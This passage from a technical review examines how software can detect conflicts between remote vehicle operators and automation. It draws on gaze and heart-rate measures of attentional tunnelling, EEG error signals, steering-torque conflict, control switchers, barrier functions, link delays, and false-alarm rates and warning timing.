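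The rules also came from the same experiment as the two examples. Tessier and Dehais report no test on people whose data weren't used to build the rules, so the examples illustrate the detector but don't show how often it would be right.

*Formal Detection of Attentional Tunneling in Human Operator-Automation Interactions* (Regis and colleagues, 2014) used an adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, which uses readable rules of the form "if this and that, then tunnelling" and learns the limits in each rule from labelled examples. The researchers collected gaze and heart data from 23 participants, trained the system on 18 of them and tested it on four others. They found that it also detected tunnelling in the test group and that the learned rules agreed with earlier research on attention.

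Testing on new people is the right approach, but four is a very small sample. A classifier that labeled each person once and was right only half the time would still get all four right in one trial out of 16. More recordings from the same four people would not help much. An eye tracker that takes 25 readings a second collects 6,000 in a four-minute mission, but they all reflect one operator's way of looking at a screen.

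### Eye movements without a map of the screen

All these gaze measures require someone to mark where the battery icon and the video are. Someone must mark them again for each new interface and whenever an operator rearranges the windows. Regis and colleagues therefore looked for signs of tunnelling in eye movements alone.

The eye mostly alternates between fixations, when it stays nearly still and takes in information, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. Their program reads the gaze position 25 times a second and groups successive positions into blocks. A block continues while the gaze stays within 1 degree of its starting point, horizontally and vertically. If the gaze leaves that square at 30 degrees per second or less, the program assumes that the eye is following something and moves the square along with it. A faster movement closes the block. The program then labels the block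 by its length:

- under 100 milliseconds, part of a saccade
- from 100 to 240 milliseconds, an "involuntary" fixation, long enough for a quick search but too short for much processing
- from 240 to 320 milliseconds, undetermined
- over 320 milliseconds, a "voluntary" fixation, in which the person extracts information

The method labels blinks separately, then uses a moving window to calculate the share of recent time that the eye has spent in each state. The equipment restricts the method's precision because it takes one reading every 40 milliseconds, so only about two readings fit between the "involuntary" and "voluntary" limits.

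The researchers applied the program to 22 people who had done the robot task. Half had seen the three ordinary cues. For the other half, a message explaining why the robot was leaving had briefly replaced the video. After the battery failure, average eye speed was lower in the group with ordinary cues, and the groups also differed in the time spent on involuntary fixations and on undetermined ones. The share of time in saccades did not differ significantly, which surprised the researchers because most fast eye movements are saccades. They suggest that the group that saw the message made larger saccades, which would raise average eye speed without changing the time spent in saccades.

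Regis and colleagues conclude that these measures can distinguish people who are tunnelled from people who are not, but their comparison does not quite establish this, because the two groups saw different screens and a video that vanishes will make anyone's eyes move. Four of the 12 people originally in the group with ordinary cues did not tunnel. Comparing them with the eight who did would be a stronger test, since all 12 saw the same thing, although the groups would be small.

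*Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction as a Marker of Visual Tunneling* (2019) takes a more mathematical approach to the same problem. A signal is self-affine if a short stretch of it, suitably rescaled, has the same statistical character as a long one. A common way to measure this is to calculate the typical size F of the fluctuations in windows of length n and fit

F(n) ∝ n^α.

A larger α means that slow drifts contribute more relative to quick movements. Calculating α requires only the direction of gaze over time. In the experiment, thirteen people used a modified version of MATB-II, a set of computer tasks that imitates a pilot's work. The scenarios varied mental workload to bring on tunnelling in some cases. A change in α is therefore hard to interpret, because a busy person who is still checking every instrument also looks around differently from an idle one.

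### A brain signal after a machine's mistake

Gaze can show that an operator missed something, and electroencephalography (EEG) can sometimes show that an operator noticed something wrong. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person sees a machine appear to make a mistake, a characteristic change in voltage follows within about half a second. Researchers call this change an error-related potential.

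The brain signal is weak, and Regis (2011) notes in *Tunnélisation Attentionnelle*, a graduation project at ISAE, that electrical disturbances easily mask it outside a controlled setting. Researchers normally have to repeat an event many times and average the recordings before the response stands out from the background, he adds. A monitor cannot average this way because it would have to recognise the response to a single event. Ricardo Chavarriaga and José del R. Millán tested single-event recognition in *Learning From EEG Error-Related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2010). People watched a cursor move towards a target and sometimes step the wrong way. The software classified the responses to single movements with about 70% accuracy, averaged over right and wrong steps. The signals also stayed stable between sessions 50 to more than 600 days apart.

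An accuracy of 70% for one cursor step is well above chance, but on a vehicle that seldom does anything unexpected, most of the resulting alarms would be false. Detection is also easier in the cursor task because each step happens at a known instant, so the software can examine the right half second of EEG. When a drone drifts slowly off its route, there is no such instant. Even for a sudden event, the software would have to measure time from when the picture appears on the operator's screen, because a satellite link can delay the picture by longer than the whole brain response lasts.

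The brain signal also depends on the operator noticing something. In the robot experiment, operators who missed the orange icon could not have reacted to it as an error. The robot might have surprised them into a response a few seconds later, when it rolled away from the target, but Dehais and colleagues did not record EEG. Such a response would have been useful alongside the eye-tracking data, because together they would show that the operator had just seen the robot do something apparently wrong and had not looked at the display that explained it. The brain signal alone would show that the operator disagreed with the robot, even though the robot was right in this case.

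### Long shifts and different operators

The ISAE participants worked for about four minutes, and their baseline heart rate came from a three-minute rest earlier in the same session. Operational shifts are longer, so a baseline measured at the start may become outdated. For example, if an operator's resting heart rate falls from 72 to 64 beats per minute during a quiet night, a sudden rise of 12 beats brings it to 76, only 4 above the original baseline. The monitor would have to keep updating the baseline, but if it did so too quickly, it would treat a long period of stress as normal.

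According to Regis, physical activity changes the heart rate, and the electrical activity of the chest muscles disturbs its measurement. The skin's electrical conductivity, which researchers use to measure sweating, also varies with temperature and pressure on the electrodes, so only brief local changes are reliable. Eye trackers need calibration for each person and often again between recordings. These measurements are easier to take in a ground control station than in a cockpit, since the operator sits indoors and does not feel the vehicle move. Still, Regis reports that a colleague at ISAE recorded eye movements during real flights in a Robin DR400 light aircraft in 2011.

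A single set of limits for detecting narrowed attention is hard to fit to every operator. A person who habitually scans the whole screen may still scan four or five areas when dangerously absorbed, while another may look at only three on an ordinary day. Software can compare operators with their own usual behaviour, but it then needs a recording of each one in normal work, and someone has to decide whether that work was normal. Error-related potentials stay stable over many months, which is encouraging for a monitor calibrated to one operator, but a classifier trained on one person may not work for the next.

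The display matters as well. Ramos (2026) compared different camera views and ways of aligning the controls with the camera by recording gaze, pupil measures and EEG from people doing precision cutting with a remotely controlled robot. Like steering towards a target, this work needs continuous visual feedback, but the operator may have several views of the same scene. An operator who switches between them often and scans many areas would look attentive by the ISAE measures, but could still be completely absorbed in the cut. The limits would therefore have to change with the camera layout, even for the same person.

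### Absorbed without a conflict, or in conflict and calm

Wickens's definition of tunnelling depends on the consequences of neglecting other things, which gaze does not show. Watching the video for 40 seconds is good practice when the robot is close to a target and everything else is in order, but it is tunnelling if the battery has failed. A detector that uses only the operator's gaze and pulse cannot distinguish these cases, which is probably why the alert turned red for both of the operators Tessier and Dehais give as examples while they were steering as instructed.

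Attention and conflict can combine in four ways, and the robot task provides examples of most of them.

| | Attention spread over the screen | Attention narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| **No conflict** | Supervising the robot on its way to the search area | Steering to the target before the battery fails |
| **Conflict** | Knowing about the battery but continuing to steer | Steering to the target without having noticed the failure |

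The lower left case is realistic. In a follow-up experiment that Tessier and Dehais report, two operators understood that the robot was returning because of its battery but kept control because they thought there was enough time to finish. Their goal still conflicted with the robot's. Such an operator might be calm and well informed, so a tunnelling detector could raise no alarm throughout the conflict. It could also raise no alarm for a bored operator whose eyes move around the screen while they think about something else.

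Physiological signals are therefore more useful for explaining a conflict than for detecting one. In the robot task, software can detect the conflict without sensors on the operator, because the robot keeps heading home and the operator keeps sending it back with the joystick. Eye tracking can then help explain why the conflict occurred. In the experiment, whether a participant had looked at the battery display was enough to separate the two groups perfectly, without fuzzy rules or heart-rate data.

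The same evidence helps with the drone in the previous section, where a missed change to Hold and a good reason for pushing the stick each ended with a probability of 0.375. Suppose the eye tracker finds no glance at the mode message, and that this happens with probability 0.9 if the operator missed the change and 0.1 if the operator noticed it. Then

P(missed | push, no glance) = (0.375 × 0.9) / (0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84.

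If the operator glances, the probability of a missed change falls to about 0.06. The values 0.9 and 0.1 are invented, and real ones would vary with the display. People can look straight at something unexpected without registering it, as Regis notes, and can notice a flashing light in their peripheral vision. Some see a change but misunderstand it, like the pilots who took the unexpected levelling-off for a failure.

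A recorded glance also leaves it uncertain whether the operator is right. After a glance, the probability that the operator had a good reason to push the stick rises to 0.56, but the probability that the operator knew the mode and pushed without a good reason is still about 0.38.

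## Measuring disagreement at the controls

If an operator steers left and the automation steers right, software can detect the disagreement by comparing the two steering inputs, without estimating what the operator has noticed, believes or wants. The comparison is simplest when both act on the same control at the same time, an arrangement called shared control.

### Opposing forces on a steering wheel

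A car's steering wheel can be turned by the driver and by a motor at once. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, measured conflict on such a wheel in a driving simulator. Let τ_H be the driver's torque (turning force) and τ_A the automation's, with left positive and right negative. Their measure is

C = −τ_H × τ_A

when the two torques have opposite signs and each is larger than 0.2 newton metres (Nm). Otherwise C is zero.

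Suppose the driver steers left with +1.5 Nm while the motor steers right with −0.8 Nm. The product is −1.2, so C = 1.2. If the motor also steered left, the product would be positive and C would be zero. C would also be zero if the motor steered right with only 0.1 Nm, because the threshold filters out torques too small to matter.

C measures how strongly the driver and the motor oppose each other, but not which one overpowers the other. If the driver applies 1.5 Nm to the left and the motor applies 0.8 Nm to the right, the wheel turns left. Swapping the two magnitudes turns it right, yet C is 1.2 in both cases. If each applies about 1.1 Nm, C is still about 1.2 and the wheel hardly moves. A monitor should therefore also record the sum of the signed torques, which is +0.7 Nm in the first case.

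The 24 drivers in the study were 23 to 36 years old and wore virtual reality headsets. In each trial they drove 1.4 km at a fixed 50 km/h along a rural road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. They controlled only the steering. After one manual trial, each driver completed eight with automation that followed a recorded path. In each of these, the path led into a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. In four trials, the driver and the automation steered together throughout. In the other four, the automation stopped steering when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 Nm, then gradually resumed once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

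After each trial, the drivers rated several statements from 1 to 10. George and colleagues had predicted that ratings for three of the statements would fall as conflict rose.

| Statement, in short | Slope | p |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle understood my intentions | −0.34 | 0.001 |
| I understood the vehicle | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| We were working towards the same goal | −0.11 | 0.31 |

Only the first prediction held. Drivers felt less understood when there was more conflict, but there was no clear evidence that they understood the vehicle less or felt less like partners.

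The researchers had made no prediction about conflict and the sense of control, but when they explored the data, they found that more conflict went with *higher* ratings for having sufficient control in the trials with joint steering (slope 0.39, p = 0.01). They had tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so this one may be due to chance. It is plausible, though, because a driver who has just forced the car away from a motorcyclist has good reason to feel in control. A monitor that treated a high C as a sign of lost control might misclassify these drivers.

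The values of C in this analysis were averaged over whole trials, so they mix the seconds around the motorcyclist with longer stretches in which a driver may have preferred a different line through a bend. George and colleagues suggest that future work measure conflict around single events, as an on-line monitor would have to do. They also point out that their automation did not understand the drivers, because it followed a recorded path. Drivers still felt understood when conflict was low, so a low C is weak evidence that the two agents share a goal.

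### From the wheel to the control station

These drivers felt the motor's resistance through the wheel of a simulated car. An ordinary joystick or mouse doesn't push back, so a remote operator can oppose the automation without feeling any resistance, and there is no force from the automation to measure at the operator's hand. Several drivers said that gentle forces on the wheel helped them understand what the automation intended. A remote operator would have to get this information from the screen. The link between conflict and feeling understood may not hold for remote operators either, since drivers tied that feeling partly to how strongly the wheel resisted them.

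The arithmetic does carry over, because software can compare any two commands for the same movement. For a ground robot, it can compare the speed v and turn rate ω that the operator commands with those that the robot's planner would choose. A simple measure is

D = √[((v_H − v_A) / v_max)² + ((ω_H − ω_A) / ω_max)²].

Dividing by the maximum values puts speed and turn rate on a common scale, which Wen's distance also requires. Suppose a robot has limits of 0.4 m/s and 0.8 rad/s. If the operator commands 0.4 m/s with a left turn of 0.4 rad/s, and the planner would choose 0.2 m/s with a right turn of 0.4 rad/s, then D = √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12. Unlike C, D is also above zero when both agents turn left but one turns more sharply, so it includes harmless differences in style as well as opposition.

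### A switcher that compares the robot with a planner

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a system that uses a similar comparison to decide who should drive. The operator can steer with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. The system is mixed-initiative, meaning that either the operator or the software can switch between these modes. A program called the control switcher does so if the robot makes poor progress, whoever is driving.

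The switcher judges progress against an "expert", which here is a path planner and not a person. The planner calculates how fast the robot would be moving towards its goal if the map were complete and the sensors were free of noise. If s_E is this ideal speed and s_R is the robot's actual speed, the error at time t is

e_t = s_E − s_R,

and the switcher smooths it with

E_t = α e_t + (1 − α) E_{t−1}.

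Chiou and colleagues set α to 0.06, so each new reading has a weight of 6%, and had the switcher act when E passed 0.07 m/s. They found these values by replaying recordings of operators who had changed modes themselves and searching for the settings that best reproduced the timing of those changes.

The robot's limited acceleration keeps the raw error to at most 0.1 m/s. If a robot that was on schedule stops completely, E after n readings is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ), which passes 0.07 at the twentieth reading. A hesitation lasting five readings raises E only to about 0.027.

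Even with this smoothing, the switcher changed modes far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy rules that let the switcher act only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing. A reversing robot is probably backing out of a tight spot, and taking over halfway could cause a collision.

The rules do not model what the operator believes, but they assume that the operator is still heading for the planner's goal. This assumption mattered a great deal when the researchers moved from a simulated robot to a real one.

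In the simulation, 16 people drove a robot through an arena and back. The researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor twice per run, and twice they distracted the operator with a task of comparing rotated shapes. Runs took 374 seconds on average when both the operator and the switcher could change modes, compared with 419 seconds when only the operator could. But the operators had completed the slower runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The switcher also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 mode changes in an average run.

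In the second experiment, 12 people sent a real robot through a university building to look for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for victims. This time the researchers varied the order of the conditions to balance out the effects of practice.

| Who could change modes | Average time | Mode changes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joypad only) | 366 s | None |
| Operator | 328 s | 9.1 |
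| Operator and switcher | 350 s | 15.1, including 3.4 by the switcher |

The switcher no longer gave a clear advantage. It was slower on average than operators who changed modes on their own, although the difference was not statistically significant. Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to struggles for control. The robot's goal in each office was the centre of the room, but some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read the letters or light it better. Others had trouble squeezing past a box that was missing from the map. The switcher detected poor progress and handed control to the autonomous driver, and the operators, who had not finished, took it back. A pause of a couple of seconds after each change did not prevent this.

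Runs in which the switcher made more changes also took longer (correlation of 0.68). The struggles may have slowed those runs, or slower operators may have triggered the switcher more often.

An operator who moves closer to read a sign is doing the job well. In these cases, only one agent was steering and no actions conflicted until the switcher intervened, so the monitoring software itself caused the conflict over control.

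*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) describes a successor to Chiou's switcher that also takes the operator's state and intent into account. In a simulated disaster site, it produced fewer struggles for control and fewer collisions than the original. The improvement required a model of the operator, which Chiou's switcher did not use.

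### Blending the two commands

Software can also mix the commands instead of choosing between them. If u_H is the operator's command and u_A is the automation's, the vehicle receives

u = λ u_A + (1 − λ) u_H,

where the weight λ lies between 0 (only the operator counts) and 1 (only the automation counts).

Suppose a robot is heading straight for a post. The operator commands a left turn of 0.6 rad/s and the planner a right turn of 0.4 rad/s. If the planner's command has weight λ = 0.3, the robot turns left at 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30 rad/s. With λ = 0.1, it turns left at 0.50 rad/s. With λ = 0.6, the two commands cancel and the robot drives into the post, which both were meant to avoid. The blended command also hides the disagreement, because it is zero both when the commands cancel and when both agents command the robot to go straight. A monitor therefore needs both commands as they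 were before blending.

*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to a four-legged robot that ten people steered between ten cylinders. The weight was 0.3 and dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. The planner also predicts the operator's next joystick command, using a model that adapts during the drive. Operators used the joystick 42% of the time, compared with 88% under manual control. Completion times and distances from the obstacles did not differ significantly.

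The joystick was therefore idle for more than half the time. An idle joystick enters the formula as u_H = 0, which is also the command for "stop", so a measure like D would register a disagreement whenever the robot was walking and the operator had simply let go. Ignoring a centred joystick prevents these false alarms, but the monitor then also misses cases where the operator released the stick to make the robot stop.

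Designers can vary λ with the distance to the goal, as one of Genua and colleagues' comparison methods does, or with the operator's inferred intent. Plain blending does not always help. *SAPS* (2026) tested several ways of combining an operator's commands with those of a pretrained robot controller. In a simulation with 14 participants, the success rate was 44% both with blending and without any help. It was 65.5% with a takeover method and 75% with a method named after the cosine, which measures how closely two directions agree.

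### Barriers against harmful commands

A barrier function sets limits on commands without deciding which agent is right. It is a quantity b that is positive while the vehicle is safe and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. The software looks for commands that satisfy

db/dt + γb ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, b may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

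For the four-legged robot, b was the distance to the centre of an obstacle minus 0.5 metres, and it could fall by at most a tenth of its value in each 0.1-second step. The robot could therefore approach at up to 1 m/s when b was 1 metre, which is above its speed limit of 0.4 m/s, but at only 0.2 m/s when b was 0.2 metres. Sambhus and colleagues let the software break this rule with a penalty, partly because an operator's command may differ from the predicted one. The robot spent an average of 1.8 seconds per trial inside the 0.5-metre margin, compared with 1.5 seconds under manual control, though it never hit anything.

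A barrier protects only against hazards its designers accounted for. One trial per person included ropes that the robot's laser scanner could not detect. The operators, who stood beside the room and could see the ropes, had to keep the robot clear of them.

People may accept a barrier more readily than other assistance. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), participants controlling a robot remotely reported less control when assistance differed from what they intended. They rated assistance more favorably when it included a barrier, but had the fewest collisions with a barrier alone.

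Assistance can also make the joint system of operator and vehicle unstable. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies an aircraft that adds the pilot's command, y_h, to the automation's, y_a, so that u = y_h + y_a. Earlier systems, including one by Uzun and Yildiz, limited y_a according to quantities such as the pilot's workload, measured while the assistance was active. Uzun and Yildiz calculate workload as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. If faulty assistance gradually pulls the aircraft off course, the pilot's workload changes, the limits shift with it, and the software keeps allowing the fault.

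Their solution is to simulate the same pilot flying without assistance and to base the limits on this simulation. One barrier is

b = η² − eᵀWe,

where e is the difference between the actual state and the simulated unassisted one, W weights the parts of that difference, and η sets how large it may become. The software then chooses the permitted assistance closest to what the automation requested. Zero assistance always satisfies the limits, so a permitted choice always exists.

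The method was tested on a simulated F-16 that had to follow a changing pitch angle. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without barriers | With barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

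Normal assistance in this simulation copies the pilot's command, so the last fault, which amplifies that assistance, always acts in the same direction as the pilot. A measure like C, which counts only opposing commands, would stay at zero while the joint system became unstable, and so would miss the most damaging of the four faults. It would detect the reversed assistance as soon as both commands passed the threshold. A measure of difference like D would detect both faults.

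The barriers removed more than half of the benefit of assistance that was working properly. The pilot was also a mathematical model, and the same model generated the unassisted reference, so the reference exactly matched how that pilot would fly without assistance. A real pilot would fly somewhat differently from any model, and the software would count that difference as a deviation caused by the assistance. The method therefore needs a good model of how the pilot moves the controls, although it doesn't need one of what the pilot believes.

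### How a slow link distorts the comparison

On a remotely operated vehicle, the operator's commands come from the ground and the automation's come from on board. In a hypothetical example, a robot weaves between posts and must change direction every second. The operator steers from a map, so a delayed image does not affect the steering, and the automation agrees with every turn. A monitor at the control station receives the automation's commands one second late.

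| Second | Operator | Automation | Automation, as received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Right | Right | Left |
| 3 | Left | Left | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Left |

From the second row on, the monitor reports complete disagreement when there is none. The delay can just as easily make it miss a real conflict. If the automation had commanded right, left, right, left, it would have disagreed with the operator from the start, but its delayed commands would match the operator's from the second row on.

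A delay causes more error when the commands change quickly. If they reverse every T seconds and arrive d seconds late, with d smaller than T, the comparison is wrong for a fraction d/T of the time. A 0.1-second delay makes the comparison wrong 10% of the time if the commands reverse every second, while a 1-second delay makes it wrong only 5% of the time if they reverse every 20 seconds. Smoothing can remove short false disagreements, but it also delays the detection of real ones.

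Time stamps from synchronised clocks solve the problem in the table, but not for an operator who steers by a delayed picture. Suppose the picture is half a second old and the operator's command takes another half second to reach the robot. Operator and automation might both turn left at the sight of the same post, but the operator's turn would arrive a second after the automation's, perhaps when the automation has already begun to turn right. To detect whether the two agree about the post, the monitor has to match each of the operator's commands with the picture that prompted it, which here would show agreement. It also has to compare the commands that act at the same moment to detect whether the two are working against each other at the wheels. Here that would show a brief but real opposition caused by the delay.

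Little of this has been tested experimentally. In the building where Chiou and colleagues ran their trials, a weak Wi-Fi signal in one office delayed both the commands and the video. The delay affected every trial, so the results cannot show how it affected the switcher.

### Opposing commands and missing commands

A measure of disagreement cannot show whether the human or the automation is right. In the driving simulator, C was high when a driver steered away from a motorcyclist whom the automation was about to hit. Operators in the ISAE robot experiment would have produced the same pattern when they kept retaking control while the robot was returning home, even though its battery really was low. Software that reduced the conflict by overruling the human would have let the car hit the motorcyclist, while overruling the automation might have left the robot stranded. Telling the two cases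 apart requires information from outside the controls, such as an obstacle in the camera image or the battery level.

The measure also depends on both agents giving commands. A supervising operator may give none for long periods, including during a conflict. When Ressac set off for the wrong waypoint, there was no human command to compare with the software's.

A monitor can partly fill this gap by comparing the vehicle's movement with the operator's last instruction, as in the simulated level-off. But this comparison relies on the assumption that the operator still wants the instruction carried out. Chiou's switcher relied on this assumption for the last destination the operator had entered. It could therefore take over a robot that stood idle while its operator was busy with another task, but for the same reason it also took over from operators who had stopped to read a sign.

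## How accurate and how early a warning must be

Every monitor will sometimes miss a conflict or raise a false alarm, for example when an operator has stopped to read a sign. How seriously the operator should take an alarm depends on how often the monitor makes each mistake and on how rare conflicts are. The operator also needs time to act, but a monitor often has to wait longer to be more accurate.

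### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor divides a mission into short time windows and decides whether each one contains a conflict. One window in 200 does. The monitor detects 90% of the conflicts and raises an alarm in 5% of the windows without one. Over 20,000 windows, the expected counts are:

| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 995 |
| No alarm | 10 | 18,905 |

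The hit rate is the share of conflicts that set off an alarm, here 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of conflict-free windows that set one off, here 995 / (995 + 18,905) = 5%. An operator who hears an alarm needs a third figure, the share of alarms that are true:

90 / (90 + 995) ≈ 8%.

There are about 11 false alarms for each true one. If each window lasts 10 seconds, that means 18 false alarms an hour.

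A better hit rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor detected every conflict, only 9% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. Song and Wolfe (2026) point out in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* that car makers have the same problem with collision warnings, because near-collisions are so rare that they account for only a small share of the warnings.

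A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses "reliability" for the share of all decisions that are correct. By that measure, the monitor above scores 95%, while one that never raised an alarm would score 99.5%.

### What false alarms and misses do to a drone pilot

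Researchers have tested imperfect alarms on people flying simulated drones, but the alarms warned of equipment failures, not conflicts with the automation. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, in which 32 and 24 participants flew a mission, searched for targets and watched gauges for failures. An automatic alert for gauge failures was 64% or 80% reliable. At 64%, its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others.

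When the alerts were less reliable, false alarms were associated with poorer detection of the failures, and misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens explain this with two kinds of dependence. Compliance is how readily an operator acts when the alert sounds, and false alarms weaken it. Reliance is how far an operator trusts that no alert means no failure, and so doesn't check the gauges. Misses weaken reliance because the operator has to keep checking.

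In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in a similar task. Each pilot faced ten failures, which lasted 30 seconds unless the pilot reported them sooner. The table shows results for failures that occurred while the pilots were inspecting a target.

| Alert | Failures detected | Time to respond | Time to first look at gauges |
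|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s |
| Always right | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4 s |

Three false alarms in the whole session were enough to produce the results in the third row. Pilots who had these false alarms looked at the gauges much later than pilots with a perfect alert, and Wickens and colleagues estimate that they spent another 7.5 seconds checking whether the alarm was real. Pilots whose alert mostly missed failures looked promptly when it did sound, but during quiet periods they spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no alert.

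Each group had only about ten pilots. For "None", the average time to respond is shorter than the average time to look, probably because the two averages come from different sets of failures. When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, and the groups with any kind of alert responded within about 3 seconds on average.

False alarms may also weaken reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students the simpler task of keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One version of the alert gave 32 false alarms and no misses in 80 trials; another gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The students with false alarms were worse at telling real failures from normal readings. They also steered less accurately than students with a perfect alert, even while the alert was silent.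 This suggests that they no longer relied on its silence either, although they still accepted 35% of the false alarms as real.

Whether false alarms or misses do more harm also depends on the operator. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, review an experiment in which false alarms did more harm to people who rated their own control of attention as high, because they began to ignore the alerts. People who rated it as low suffered more from misses because they relied on the alerts too much. Chen and colleagues also report Lees and Lee's finding that alarms with a legitimate cause can increase trust and compliance even when the operator doesn't need to act. For example, an operator who deliberately climbs to avoid a crane doesn't need a conflict monitor's alarm about the altitude hold, but will see why it sounded.

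### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon later combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies to find how reliable an aid must be before it is better than none. As Rein and colleagues describe it, they scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Designers often treat 70% as a minimum.

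Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They obtained

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

where d is the difference from unaided performance in standard deviations. It is zero at a reliability of 65%, but the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found any harm from the aid. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. One of the two was Dixon and Wickens's drone study, where even the alert with 80% reliability brought no measurable benefit.

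Later experiments give different thresholds for different tasks. Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, put the reliability at which an aid has no effect at about 55% for people identifying types of vehicle. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved detection, while one with 60% did not. But people's use of the 60% aid was the closest to optimal, and they wasted much of the information from the more reliable aids. The display matters too. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, describes a 2024 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues on unmanned-vehicle missions, in which more information about the automation's advice made people less likely to reject it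 wrongly when its reliability was 65%, but not when it was 90%.

The bigger problem for a conflict monitor is that its measured reliability depends on how many uneventful moments the tester counts. Rein and colleagues showed this with the FAA's Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers about aircraft that will come too close to each other. The software's reliability was above the confidence interval for the threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no warning, and below the interval when they counted none of these pairs.

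The monitor in the worked example would easily pass a 70% test, although only 8% of its alarms would be true. About two thirds of the alarms from Dixon and Wickens's false-alarm-prone alert were true, and it still did harm. Rein and colleagues found no dependable link between the share of true alarms and performance, although that share looks like a better standard. In one of their studies, people searching an artificial display did much better with an aid whose alarms were true only 23% of the time. They had nothing else to do, so they lost little by checking false alarms. In every study with a known figure, more than 8% of the alarms were true, so these studies don't show how a busy remote pilot would cope with the monitor in the example.

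### The time budget

Five steps must fit between the first sign of a conflict and the harm it would cause: the monitor observes long enough to detect the conflict, it computes a result, the radio link carries the warning and the operator's command, the operator responds, and the vehicle manoeuvres. The lead time begins only after observation and computation, and the manoeuvre must start before it ends.

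For example, if the climb that followed an autopilot disconnection in the ten-pilot experiment happened on a drone with the monitor on board, the drone would leave its permitted altitude range after 32 seconds. For the observation step, *Federated Flight Anomaly Detection with Self-Supervised Forecasting* (Sezgin, 2026) measured how quickly software detected faults in recorded drone flights.

| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
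|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3.4 s | Median detection delay measured by Sezgin, for aircraft faults |
| Computation | 0.1 s | Assumed |
| Link, both ways | 1.0 s | Satellite delay reported by Hobbs |
| Operator's response | 4.8 s | Mean measured by Wickens and colleagues, busy pilots with a perfect alert |
| Manoeuvre | 5.0 s | Assumed |
| **Total** | **14.3 s** | |

The lead time is 32 − 3.4 − 0.1 − 5 = 23.5 seconds, of which the link and the operator need only 5.8. But with the alert that mostly gave false alarms, the mean response took 23.3 seconds. Including the 8.5 seconds already subtracted, the total rises to 32.8 seconds, which exceeds the original 32 and makes the warning too late. Because false alarms can slow the operator's response, a designer cannot set the accuracy and the timing of a warning separately.

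Many operators are slower than average, so a budget based on averages looks safer than it is. The participants in Wickens and colleagues' experiment also only had to report a failure. Those in the ten-pilot experiment had to work out what to do, and they took 3 to 37 seconds to act on the disconnection. Supervising several vehicles may add delay. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, an operator watching five drones took 5 seconds on average just to detect a fault, even on a display that the researchers had redesigned to make faults easier to detect.

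### Waiting longer or warning earlier

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If the monitor in the first example required two suspicious windows in a row, and its errors in successive windows were independent, its false-alarm rate would fall to 0.05² = 0.25% and its hit rate to 0.9² = 81%. The share of alarms that were true would rise from 8% to 62%, but each warning would come one window later.

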